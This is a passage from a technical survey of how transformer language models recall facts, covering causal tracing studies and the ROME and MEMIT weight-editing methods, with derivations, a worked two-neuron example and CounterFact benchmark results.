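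In a 2023 study of recall, Geva and colleagues tested the role of the relation differently. They stopped the final token from attending to certain earlier tokens, over nine layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this had the most effect came earlier. The relation thus reaches the final token before the subject does, and the prediction depends on both. A causal trace that adds noise only to the subject does not show either result.

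*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows that the results of causal tracing depend heavily on which words a researcher scrambles. Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the end. When Zhang and Nanda scrambled the second "John", they missed at least two of the three heads. When they scrambled the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with nearly every version of the method.

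### Noise, windows and scoring

Causal tracing needs enough noise to produce a measurable effect. When Meng and colleagues lowered the standard deviation of the noise from three times that of the embeddings to one, the total effects became so small that they could hardly make out the indirect effects. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings did work, though with smaller effects. They concluded that the results are robust under different noise settings. That conclusion is fair for the kinds of noise they tried, but all of them replace a name with something that is not a name.

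Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in another name, which is closer to what Vig and colleagues had done. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five neighbouring layers. With noise, the effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. With swapped names, the peak hardly stood out. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

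Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in training, and that it then behaves abnormally. Their evidence is that, in the task with John and Mary, the name-copying heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average on clean sentences, but under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. A less damaging explanation is that noise removes more information than swapping the subject does. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum leaves a famous building in the sentence, so a restored state has to supply only *which* building it is. Noise also destroys the type of thing, so a restored state is credited with supplying both. If so, the larger peak is real, but much of it is not specific to the fact.

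Zhang and Nanda say explicitly that they do not consider the results from noise illusory, and their data do not support discarding those results altogether. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping inputs gave a peak up to four times sharper than adding noise did. It is hard to predict which method will give the sharper peak, which is a reason to run both.

The number of layers restored together has a similar effect. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With the original settings, which used noise and scored by probability, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Single layers showed a weak peak or none. Restoring a window may stop noisy information from re-entering between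 the restored layers, or the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. In both cases the peak is an effect of the whole window, and the MLP peak at layer 17 in the 2022 paper covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network.

The third choice is how to score the answer. A model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, for example the score of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", because it cancels out anything that raises all city names equally. They added up the effects of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

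| How they damaged the prompt | Ratio, scored by probability | Ratio, scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When Zhang and Nanda used noise and measured the logit difference, the middle of the subject's name mattered more than its end. This makes the last-subject-token part of the hypothesis look much less exact than the 2022 averages suggest. However, their experiments concern MLP outputs and don't directly test the peak of 8.7 points for whole hidden states.

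*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still describes causal attribution, which includes causal tracing, as the "gold standard" for localization. That is reasonable because causal tracing intervenes in the network, while other methods only look for correlations. But it is not a gold standard for finding the exact layer, because the result changes with settings that the researcher chooses.

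### Later accounts of how models recall facts

Geva and colleagues propose that, during recall, MLP layers supply attributes of the subject and attention then picks one out. To test the first step, they converted the hidden state at the last subject token into a ranking of words and took the top 50. By the upper layers, close to half of these words occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "armor". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at this token reduced the share of words found in those passages by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

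That agrees with Meng and colleagues about the MLP layers and the last subject token, but it attributes much of the processing to lower layers and gives attention a different role. In 68.2% of the queries, the output of some attention layer at the final token already had the right answer as its top word, while the same was true of an MLP layer in only 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention was not just copying a top-ranked word from there. For 30.2% of these attention events in GPT-2, the researchers found a head whose own weights link the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

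Part of what a model knows about the Space Needle may therefore be in the attention weights, which the localized-storage hypothesis leaves out. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because reading a hidden state or a weight matrix as a ranking of words is an approximation, and Geva and colleagues say it is less accurate in early layers. But their blocking experiments do not depend on this approximation.

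In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to go from layers down to neurons. Their team at Google DeepMind studied how a network stores many facts in superposition, where the facts share the same neurons, using the narrow task of naming the sport that an athlete plays. They reduced the recall step to five MLP layers from a trained language model, which turn the combined vectors of an athlete's name into a representation of the sport. These layers got 86% of a filtered set of athletes right, which supports the view that MLP layers do the lookup, at least for this kind of fact. But the researchers could not tell where in the five layers a fact was stored, and by their own account they mostly failed at the more ambitious goal of explaining how the neurons carry out the lookup.

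Other accounts do not assume a single route. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) directly contradicts the idea that one stretch of layers retrieves a fact. If several mechanisms each supply part of "Seattle", restoring one good state can bring the answer back even though that state is not its only source, and a causal trace would look much the same as it would with a single route.

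### The same pattern in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on GPT-2 models with 334 million and 774 million weights, on GPT-J, and on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. All of them had an early site at the last subject token, where the MLP layers played a large role, but the peak layer differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also mattered more at that token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that a network with fewer layers has to read the whole name in one or two steps.

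Masked diffusion models are a harder test because they don't generate text from left to right, but start with blanks and fill them in over several passes. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models and found the two sites in each: an early one at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late one at the answer's position, mainly in attention. Switching off MLP layers and a separate gradient-based method both identified the same early region. The two sites are therefore unlikely to be a by-product of left-to-right generation, though causal tracing is biased towards the subject's tokens in any model.

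In mixture-of-experts models, an MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* adapts the restored run to this design and scores it by the difference between the logits of the true answer and a false one. Since two tokens that pass through the same layer may use different weights, the search for a fact's location can use a smaller unit than the layer.

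*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) provides the clearest exception. It compared several families of models that generate text from left to right. In GPT-based models, early MLP layers played the key role, as earlier work had found. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, attention mattered more than the MLP layers. The MLP part of the hypothesis, which has the best support in GPT-2 XL, may therefore not hold for every transformer.

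## ROME: rewriting one fact in one layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then proposed testing the localized-storage hypothesis by writing a new fact directly into the weights of one middle layer, in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of the ROME paper. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. In GPT-2 XL they used layer 18, which they took to be the centre of the MLP effect in the traces.

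ROME relies on the per-layer version of the key-value reading, in which a layer's neuron activations together form the key, $k$, and the second matrix, $W$, turns it into the value $v = Wk$. ROME changes only $W$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it needs a key that represents the Space Needle, a value that makes the rest of the network answer "Paris", and a change to $W$ that maps the key to the value.

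### The precursor in image models

The editing formula comes from work on networks that generate images. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited a network that produces pictures of churches. They changed its rule for drawing the tops of towers into a rule for drawing treetops, so it drew trees growing out of the towers. In another edit, a user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head in one picture and marked a few other horses' heads, and the network then drew hats on horses in general. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) describes the aim as rewriting one association between a key and a value while disturbing the layer as little as possible.

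Bau and colleagues treated a layer as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying the matrix $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ by $k_j$ gives exactly $v_j$, because every other term in the sum is zero. Real keys overlap, so the matrix can return only approximate values, and the best matrix is the one with the smallest total squared error. Meng and colleagues apply this approach to language models, and their project page describes each association as a slice of the whole matrix.

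### Choosing the key

Because the traces had pointed to the last subject token, ROME takes its key there. The model reads text ending in "Space Needle", and the method records the neuron activations in layer 18 at the token "le". These activations depend partly on the words before the name, so ROME puts short random texts in front of it and averages the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

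Here $s$ is the subject and $x_j$ is one of the random texts, which the model itself generates. Meng and colleagues give the number of texts as 50 in the body of the paper and 20 in the appendix. Averaging over these texts raised the method's overall score on their main test only modestly, from 86.1 without any added text to 89.2, and using longer texts or more of them made almost no difference.

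GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so at "le" it has no information yet about whether the sentence concerns the tower's city, height or architect. The key therefore identifies the subject but not the relation. Anything ROME attaches to this key will enter the hidden state whenever the name comes up, and the later layers have to determine when it is relevant.

### Choosing the value

ROME finds the value by trial and adjustment. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a candidate vector $z$, lets the rest of the network run, and changes $z$ to lower this loss:

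$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{P}_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\Big)$$

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the new object $o^*$, here "Paris", after the prompt $p$, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The second term uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions after another prompt, $p'$, of the form "Space Needle is a", have moved from those of the unedited model. This term is meant to keep the Space Needle a tower while its city changes, and so prevent what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". The vector found by this search is $v_*$.

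The search changes no weights. It runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05. Since neither term of the loss can be negative, a loss of 0.05 means that the model gives "Paris" a probability of about 95% or more, averaged over the random texts. A successful search therefore finds an output that produces the new answer on the editing prompt. The remaining step is to make the layer return that output.

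The later layers still receive information about the Space Needle from the unedited layers, including anything that points to Seattle. The search optimizes the network's final output, so it looks for a value strong enough to outweigh that information.

### Changing the weights

The last step makes the layer return $v_*$ for $k_*$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ be the corresponding values, and assume that $W$ is the best least-squares fit to these pairs. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that still fits them as closely as possible but returns the new value exactly:

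$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Write $C = KK^\top$. The original matrix satisfies $WC = VK^\top$, the standard condition for a least-squares fit. The constraint adds one term, so that $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$, where $\Lambda$ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels $VK^\top$ and leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for the new matrix, and then choosing $\Lambda$ to meet the constraint, gives

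$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the target output and the layer's current output. The matrix $C$ describes which patterns of neuron activation are common. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, taken at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles, not only names. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of common patterns, so the edit responds mostly to what is unusual about the Space Needle's key.

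The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how this structure can help identify which layer of a model was edited with ROME. The structure comes from the edit, so it doesn't show where the original fact was.

For any other key $k$, the output of the layer changes by

$$\hat W k - W k = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,\big(v_* - Wk_*\big).$$

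So every input receives some multiple of the same shift. The multiple is 1 for the Space Needle's own key, should be near 0 for most text, and may be somewhere in between for a subject with a similar key, such as another landmark.

The old values $V$ drop out of the derivation, so ROME's update can be computed without knowing what the layer stored. Bau and colleagues pointed out that the direction of the update depends on the key and on general statistics of the keys "regardless of any stored value". The formula doesn't depend on the assumption that the layer is a memory either. Minimizing the average change in the layer's output on ordinary text, subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$, gives the same $\hat W$, and Bau and colleagues started from a goal of roughly this form. A successful edit is therefore consistent with the associative-memory interpretation but is not a strong test of it.

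### A worked example with a 2×2 matrix

Take a layer with only two neurons and two output values, where

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the edit, the layer returns every key unchanged, so $k_*$ gives $(1,1)$. The edit should make it give $(3,0)$.

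The gap is $(3,0) - (1,1) = (2,-1)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac12, 1)$, the denominator is $\tfrac12 + 1 = \tfrac32$, and $\Lambda = (\tfrac43, -\tfrac23)$. The new matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac43\\-\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac53 & \tfrac43\\ -\tfrac13 & \tfrac13\end{pmatrix},$$

which sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,0)$ exactly.

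What happens to the other keys depends on their overlap with $(\tfrac12, 1)$:

| Key | Overlap with $(\tfrac12, 1)$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, the edited key | $\tfrac32$ | $(1,1)$ | $(3,0)$ |
| $(2,-1)$ | $0$ | $(2,-1)$ | $(2,-1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $1$ | $(0,1)$ | $(\tfrac43,\tfrac13)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $\tfrac12$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac53,-\tfrac13)$ |

The key $(2,-1)$ has no overlap, so its output stays the same. The output for $(0,1)$ moves by the full $\Lambda$. The output for $(1,0)$ moves by only half of it, because the first neuron is more active according to $C$ and the formula changes that neuron's weights less. If $(0,1)$ were the key of another building in Seattle, the edit would move that building's output two-thirds of the way from Seattle to Paris.

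The original matrix only copied its input and had no entry linking $k_*$ to any city, but the formula still installed the new pair. It would do the same in a layer that always output zero. With $W = 0$ and everything else as before, $\Lambda = (2,0)$ and the new matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, which also sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,0)$. The old output affects the update only through the gap between it and the target, so the algebra works the same way whether the layer held the old fact, a different fact about the same subject or nothing relevant.

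That leaves two ways for an edit to fail in a real model. The key may not pick out the subject cleanly enough, so the edit affects other text or misses some phrasings. Alternatively, the later layers may be unable to use a change made at that layer and token. Both failures depend on how the network processes a name rather than directly on where training stored the old fact.

ROME's update needs only a matrix that turns one vector into another, so it can be applied to language models without attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to three different matrices inside Mamba, one such model design, and compares the results layer by layer with edits to Pythia, a transformer of similar size.

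### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues were not satisfied with the existing tests for editing methods. The usual one, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is a set of questions with true answers, and it measures specificity on a randomly chosen unrelated fact. On 10,000 of its records, ROME gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of the reworded ones. Two competing methods trained on zsRE did better on the reworded questions, at 90.0% and 99.3%. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was between 23% and 25% for every method and for the unedited model, so that part of the test barely distinguished specific edits from ones that also changed other facts.

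Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that test whether an editor can make a model assert something false. This is harder than installing a true fact, because the model may already give the true answer a high probability, as it often did in earlier benchmarks. The facts come from ParaRel, the dataset that Dai and colleagues used with BERT. Each false object comes from another fact with the same relation, so that, for example, one city replaces another.

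One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The editing prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". A typical record has two *paraphrase prompts*, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten *neighbourhood prompts* about other subjects for which the original answer is true. Here those subjects include the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society, which should both remain in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such subjects because their keys are likely to be close to the edited one, where a linear update does the most damage. A few *generation prompts* use the fact indirectly, for example by having the model continue a sentence about restaurants near the university's headquarters.

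The main scores are percentages of prompts:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the false object is more probable than the true one on the editing prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share on the reworded prompts, and measures generalization.
- The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbouring subjects for which the true object is still more probable than the false one, and measures specificity.

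The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is low if any one of them is low. CounterFact also records the average size of the lead in probability points. For longer text, it measures how repetitive the model's writing is and how closely its vocabulary matches Wikipedia articles about things that do have the new attribute. If the edit places Gazi University in Glasgow, the model's text about it should share words with articles about institutions that are in Glasgow.

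### ROME against other editing methods

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several other ways to change a model. Fine-tuning means further training, here on the single new statement and only on the second MLP matrix of one layer. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but limits how far any weight can move. KE and MEND each train a second network to predict the weight changes that will insert a statement, and the researchers tested both as released and after training on CounterFact. They also ran the knowledge-neuron method. The results for GPT-2 XL cover 7,500 records:

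| Method, GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
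| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

For GPT-J they used 2,000 records and fewer methods:

| Method, GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
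| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three scores in both models. After fine-tuning, the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases, but also gave it for most of the neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning left the neighbours largely unchanged but failed on about half of the paraphrases. ROME's neighbourhood score was only 2.7 points below that of the unedited GPT-2 XL, although later tests of specificity are harder. ROME also did well in smaller GPT-2 models, with combined scores of 87.4 and 88.2.

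The knowledge-neuron method hardly worked, with an efficacy score of 28.7 compared with 22.2 for the unedited model. This supports the view that editing a few neurons chosen by attribution is a poor way to change a fact in GPT-2 XL. It is weaker evidence against the BERT results, because Meng and colleagues ran another group's reimplementation of the method with its default settings, but tuned the layer and limits for the two kinds of fine-tuning.

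The comparison between ROME and the fine-tuning baselines is better evidence about technique than about location, because the methods differ in how they compute the change as well as in where they make it. Meng and colleagues used 50 records to search for the best layer for ordinary fine-tuning, and chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of 28 in GPT-J. For constrained fine-tuning they chose layer 0, the first, in both models. If edits worked best where a model stores its facts, fine-tuning the same kind of weights should also have worked best in the middle layers. Unconstrained training may have other side effects there, but the best layer evidently depends on the technique.

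### What the scores imply about the old facts

The row for the unedited GPT-2 XL shows that the model already preferred the false object to the true one in 22.2% of cases, so it is doubtful that those cases had an old fact to replace. Many of the other facts were weak too, since the true object led by only 4.8 probability points on average. The causal traces used only facts that the model completed correctly, with an average probability of 27.0%. The traces and the main editing results therefore describe different populations of facts. ROME's near-perfect efficacy covers both the facts that GPT-2 XL knew and those it didn't, as the 2×2 example would lead us to expect.

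After a ROME edit, the false object's probability exceeded the true object's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the editing prompt and 62.7 points on paraphrases. The model gave the false object a much higher probability than it had given the true one before the edit. The large gap on the editing prompt follows from the search for $v_*$, which aims for a probability of about 95%. That gap is at least as consistent with an override as with replacing one stored entry with another of the same kind.

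### The text that edited models write

The strongest evidence in ROME's favour is probably the text that edited models generate, because the edit sets the answer to only one prompt. After an edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-J generated directions from Berlin that included a train to Rome. Its answer to a question about what stood opposite the tower was the Vatican, and it also mentioned the Colosseum. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated a description of the island's surroundings that included Loch Lomond. Neither edit mentioned trains or lakes. The rest of the network used the new vector in its usual processing of places, so later layers must be able to use ROME's value for more than repeating one word.

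The methods produced different text when used to make Pierre Curie a medical researcher. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie often worked with his wife Marie on radiation research. After ROME, his collaborator was a "fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and after ordinary fine-tuning it was also a physician, Louis Pasteur. With constrained fine-tuning, one continuation had Curie working on vaccines and another credited him with discovering radium. MEND was similarly inconsistent. KE's text ended up repeating the word "medicine".

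A ROME edit sometimes changed what kind of thing the model described. When ROME changed the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, one continuation described it as a standard for Microsoft Office, though another still described it as a game. The model also makes up details to fit an edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that these are likely to be false. They add that an edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about a tower does not change its output when the answer should be the tower's name.

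Human readers broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the unedited GPT-2 XL, ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits, making 150 judgements. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact than the text from constrained fine-tuning. However, they were 1.3 times less likely to rate ROME's text as more fluent, a loss that the automatic measure of repetitiveness had not detected. When the inserted fact was that Tirana's twin city is Shanghai, all three raters found ROME's text the most consistent, because it went on to discuss China, and the fine-tuned model's text the most fluent. The sample is small, and constrained fine-tuning was already known to generalize badly.

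### "Knowing" and "saying"

Meng and colleagues also used editing to test their interpretation of the two sites in their traces. They think the model knows a fact in the middle MLP layers at the subject and prepares to say a particular word in the late attention layers. If so, editing late attention should teach the model to repeat a sentence without changing what it knows.

The ROME paper compared ROME with attention edits on 350 CounterFact records. The attention method, AttnEdit, trained the weights of all the attention heads in layer 33, with a limit on how far each weight could move. Both methods made the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome when given the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome, while the model with the attention edit described a symbol of France and referred to the French Revolution. On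 average, too, the attention edits largely failed to generalize.

The difference fits their hypothesis, but the training method could explain AttnEdit's poor generalization at least as much as the location of the edit. AttnEdit is constrained fine-tuning, and constrained fine-tuning of an MLP layer also generalized badly, with a paraphrase score of 48.7 in GPT-2 XL. A fair comparison would make the same kind of edit at both sites.

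### The sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues applied ROME throughout the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, varying both the layer they changed and the token from which they took the key. They scored each combination for generalization and specificity. This is a better test of location than a single successful edit because it also shows where the same method fails.

Edits worked best when the key came from the last subject token. With that key, generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave poor generalization, poor specificity or both. This pattern resembled the early site in the causal traces, and Meng and colleagues concluded that they had an accurate understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

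The sweep shows that ROME cannot install a well-behaved fact at every point in the network, and it confirms that the last subject token in the middle layers is a good place to intervene. It is also evidence that the traces carry some information about editing, at least when averaged over many facts. It does not establish that facts are stored there, because there are other reasons to expect the same pattern.

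If ROME took its key from "Space", the edit would affect prompts about the Space Shuttle as well as the Space Needle, because the model has not yet processed "Needle" at that token. If it took the key from "of", at the end of the prompt, the edit might affect many sentences that ask for a city, and a paraphrase might not have "of" in that position. The last subject token is the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole name, which all the phrasings share. ROME would therefore probably work best there even if the old fact were stored somewhere else.

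The two limits that shape the peak in causal tracing also apply to edits. A change at "le" can come in a layer before the model has put the name together, or in one too late to affect the answer. The two experiments may therefore give similar layers because of these limits, whichever weights supply "Seattle".

The lower limit of the layer range also looks less definite than the upper one. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reports independent tests of ROME, points out that in the published sweep, edits to early layers still generalize while edits to late layers do not. The author takes this as a sign that factual knowledge is less local than the paper suggests, and concludes that "we still don't really know where the knowledge is stored". If generalization peaks at layer 18 but is still good well below it, the sweep shows which layers are too late to edit more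 clearly than it shows where facts are stored.

The sweep also gives only the average success at each layer. If any middle layer can hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, these averages can't show which layer holds a particular fact.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how an edit could succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. It studies interventions that change a model's internal activations only along chosen directions, and finds that they can work by switching on a dormant circuit, a route through the network that could affect the answer but normally does not. It then relates ROME's weight changes to interventions of this kind in several layers. Using a dormant route is acceptable for an editing tool, since its purpose is to change the model, but the paper argues that it is a mistake to infer from ROME's success that the edited layer stores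 the fact. The sweep cannot rule out that edits work through a dormant route, because it includes no layer that the researchers knew, independently of the edits, to lack the fact.

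## MEMIT: rewriting thousands of facts across several layers

ROME installs one fact at a time, and repeated use soon damages the model. In GPT-J it handled 10 CounterFact edits well, but its scores were already falling at 32. Its developers therefore built MEMIT, which installs thousands of facts in one operation. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and tests it with up to 10,000 facts. MEMIT divides each new fact among five or six layers, but its success does not by itself show that training spreads facts over layers too.

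### Many facts in one matrix

ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT drops that requirement and fits the new key-value pairs in the same way as the old ones, with as little squared error as possible overall. Let the columns of $K_0$ and $M_0$ be the keys and values that the layer already handles, and those of $K_1$ and $M_1$ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes

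$$\|\hat W K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - M_1\|^2.$$

Write $W_0$ for the original matrix and $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^\top$. The old values cancel as they did for ROME, which leaves the update $\Delta = \hat W - W_0$:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1.$$

Each column of $R$ is the difference between the output needed for one new fact and the layer's current output. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ corrects for overlap among the new keys, and $C_0$ for overlap with the old ones. As in ROME, the researchers estimate $C_0$ from Wikipedia text, but they also multiply it by a constant, 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger constant better preserves the model's original behaviour but makes the edits less effective.

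For a single fact, this formula gives the ROME update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the two-neuron example used for ROME, $s$ is 1.5, so MEMIT makes 60% of ROME's change and sends the edited key to $(2.2, 0.4)$ instead of $(3, 0)$. The smaller change is probably why ROME generalizes slightly better than MEMIT when there are few edits. With many edits, the updates must be calculated jointly. When Lee, Shin and colleagues computed MEMIT updates separately for 12 languages and added them up, accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B was 0% (*Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, 2026).

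### Dividing the change among layers

MEMIT first picks a range of layers. For each fact, it then finds the hidden state that the model should have at the last subject token in the top layer of that range, using the same kind of search as ROME. For GPT-J, the researchers limit the change to three-quarters of the norm of the original hidden state.

MEMIT then updates the layers in order from lowest to highest, which in GPT-J means layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 gets an update meant to supply one-sixth of the required change. MEMIT runs the model again to measure what is still missing, updates layer 4 to supply one-fifth of that, and continues until layer 8, which has to supply all of the remainder. Later layers can therefore make up for shortfalls in earlier ones. Meng and colleagues split the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes do less harm.

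"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" chose which layers to edit by repeating the GPT-2 XL freezing experiment on GPT-J, using 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. It kept the layers where freezing the MLP outputs most reduced the effect of a restored state. The reduction became small after layer 8. For GPT-NeoX, it used layers 6 to 10.

### Results for 10,000 edits

The main test inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact. The fine-tuning baseline changed only layer 21 of GPT-J, with a penalty on large weights.

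| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 |

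ROME's scores are all close to 50, which is what a model would get by choosing at random between the true and false objects. Fine-tuning inserted the facts but made the model's writing much more repetitive. Its score for varied text fell from 622 to 294, while MEMIT's was 620. MEMIT also inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, with an efficacy of 96.7% on the original questions and 89.7% on reworded ones. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J answered only 0.9% of unrelated zsRE questions correctly, down from 27.0%.

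MEMIT differs from ROME both in editing several layers and in fitting all the facts together rather than adding them in sequence, so its lead over ROME doesn't isolate the benefit of using several layers. A separate experiment compared versions of MEMIT that edited different layers. Using more layers within the traced range improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers worked considerably worse, and so did editing attention.

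### Does success across layers mean that facts are spread out?

The benefit of editing more layers fits the idea that training spreads each fact over several layers, since editing them all would reach more of the original. But the benefit would also appear if MEMIT only added a new answer on top of the old one. The layers' outputs add up, so six partial additions can have the same effect as one large one, wherever the old fact was, and the smaller change to each layer would disturb other subjects less.

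The equal split also poorly matches any particular pattern of storage, because MEMIT gives layer 3 the same share of every fact. If training had stored one fact mostly in layer 4 and another mostly in layer 7, the split would match neither.

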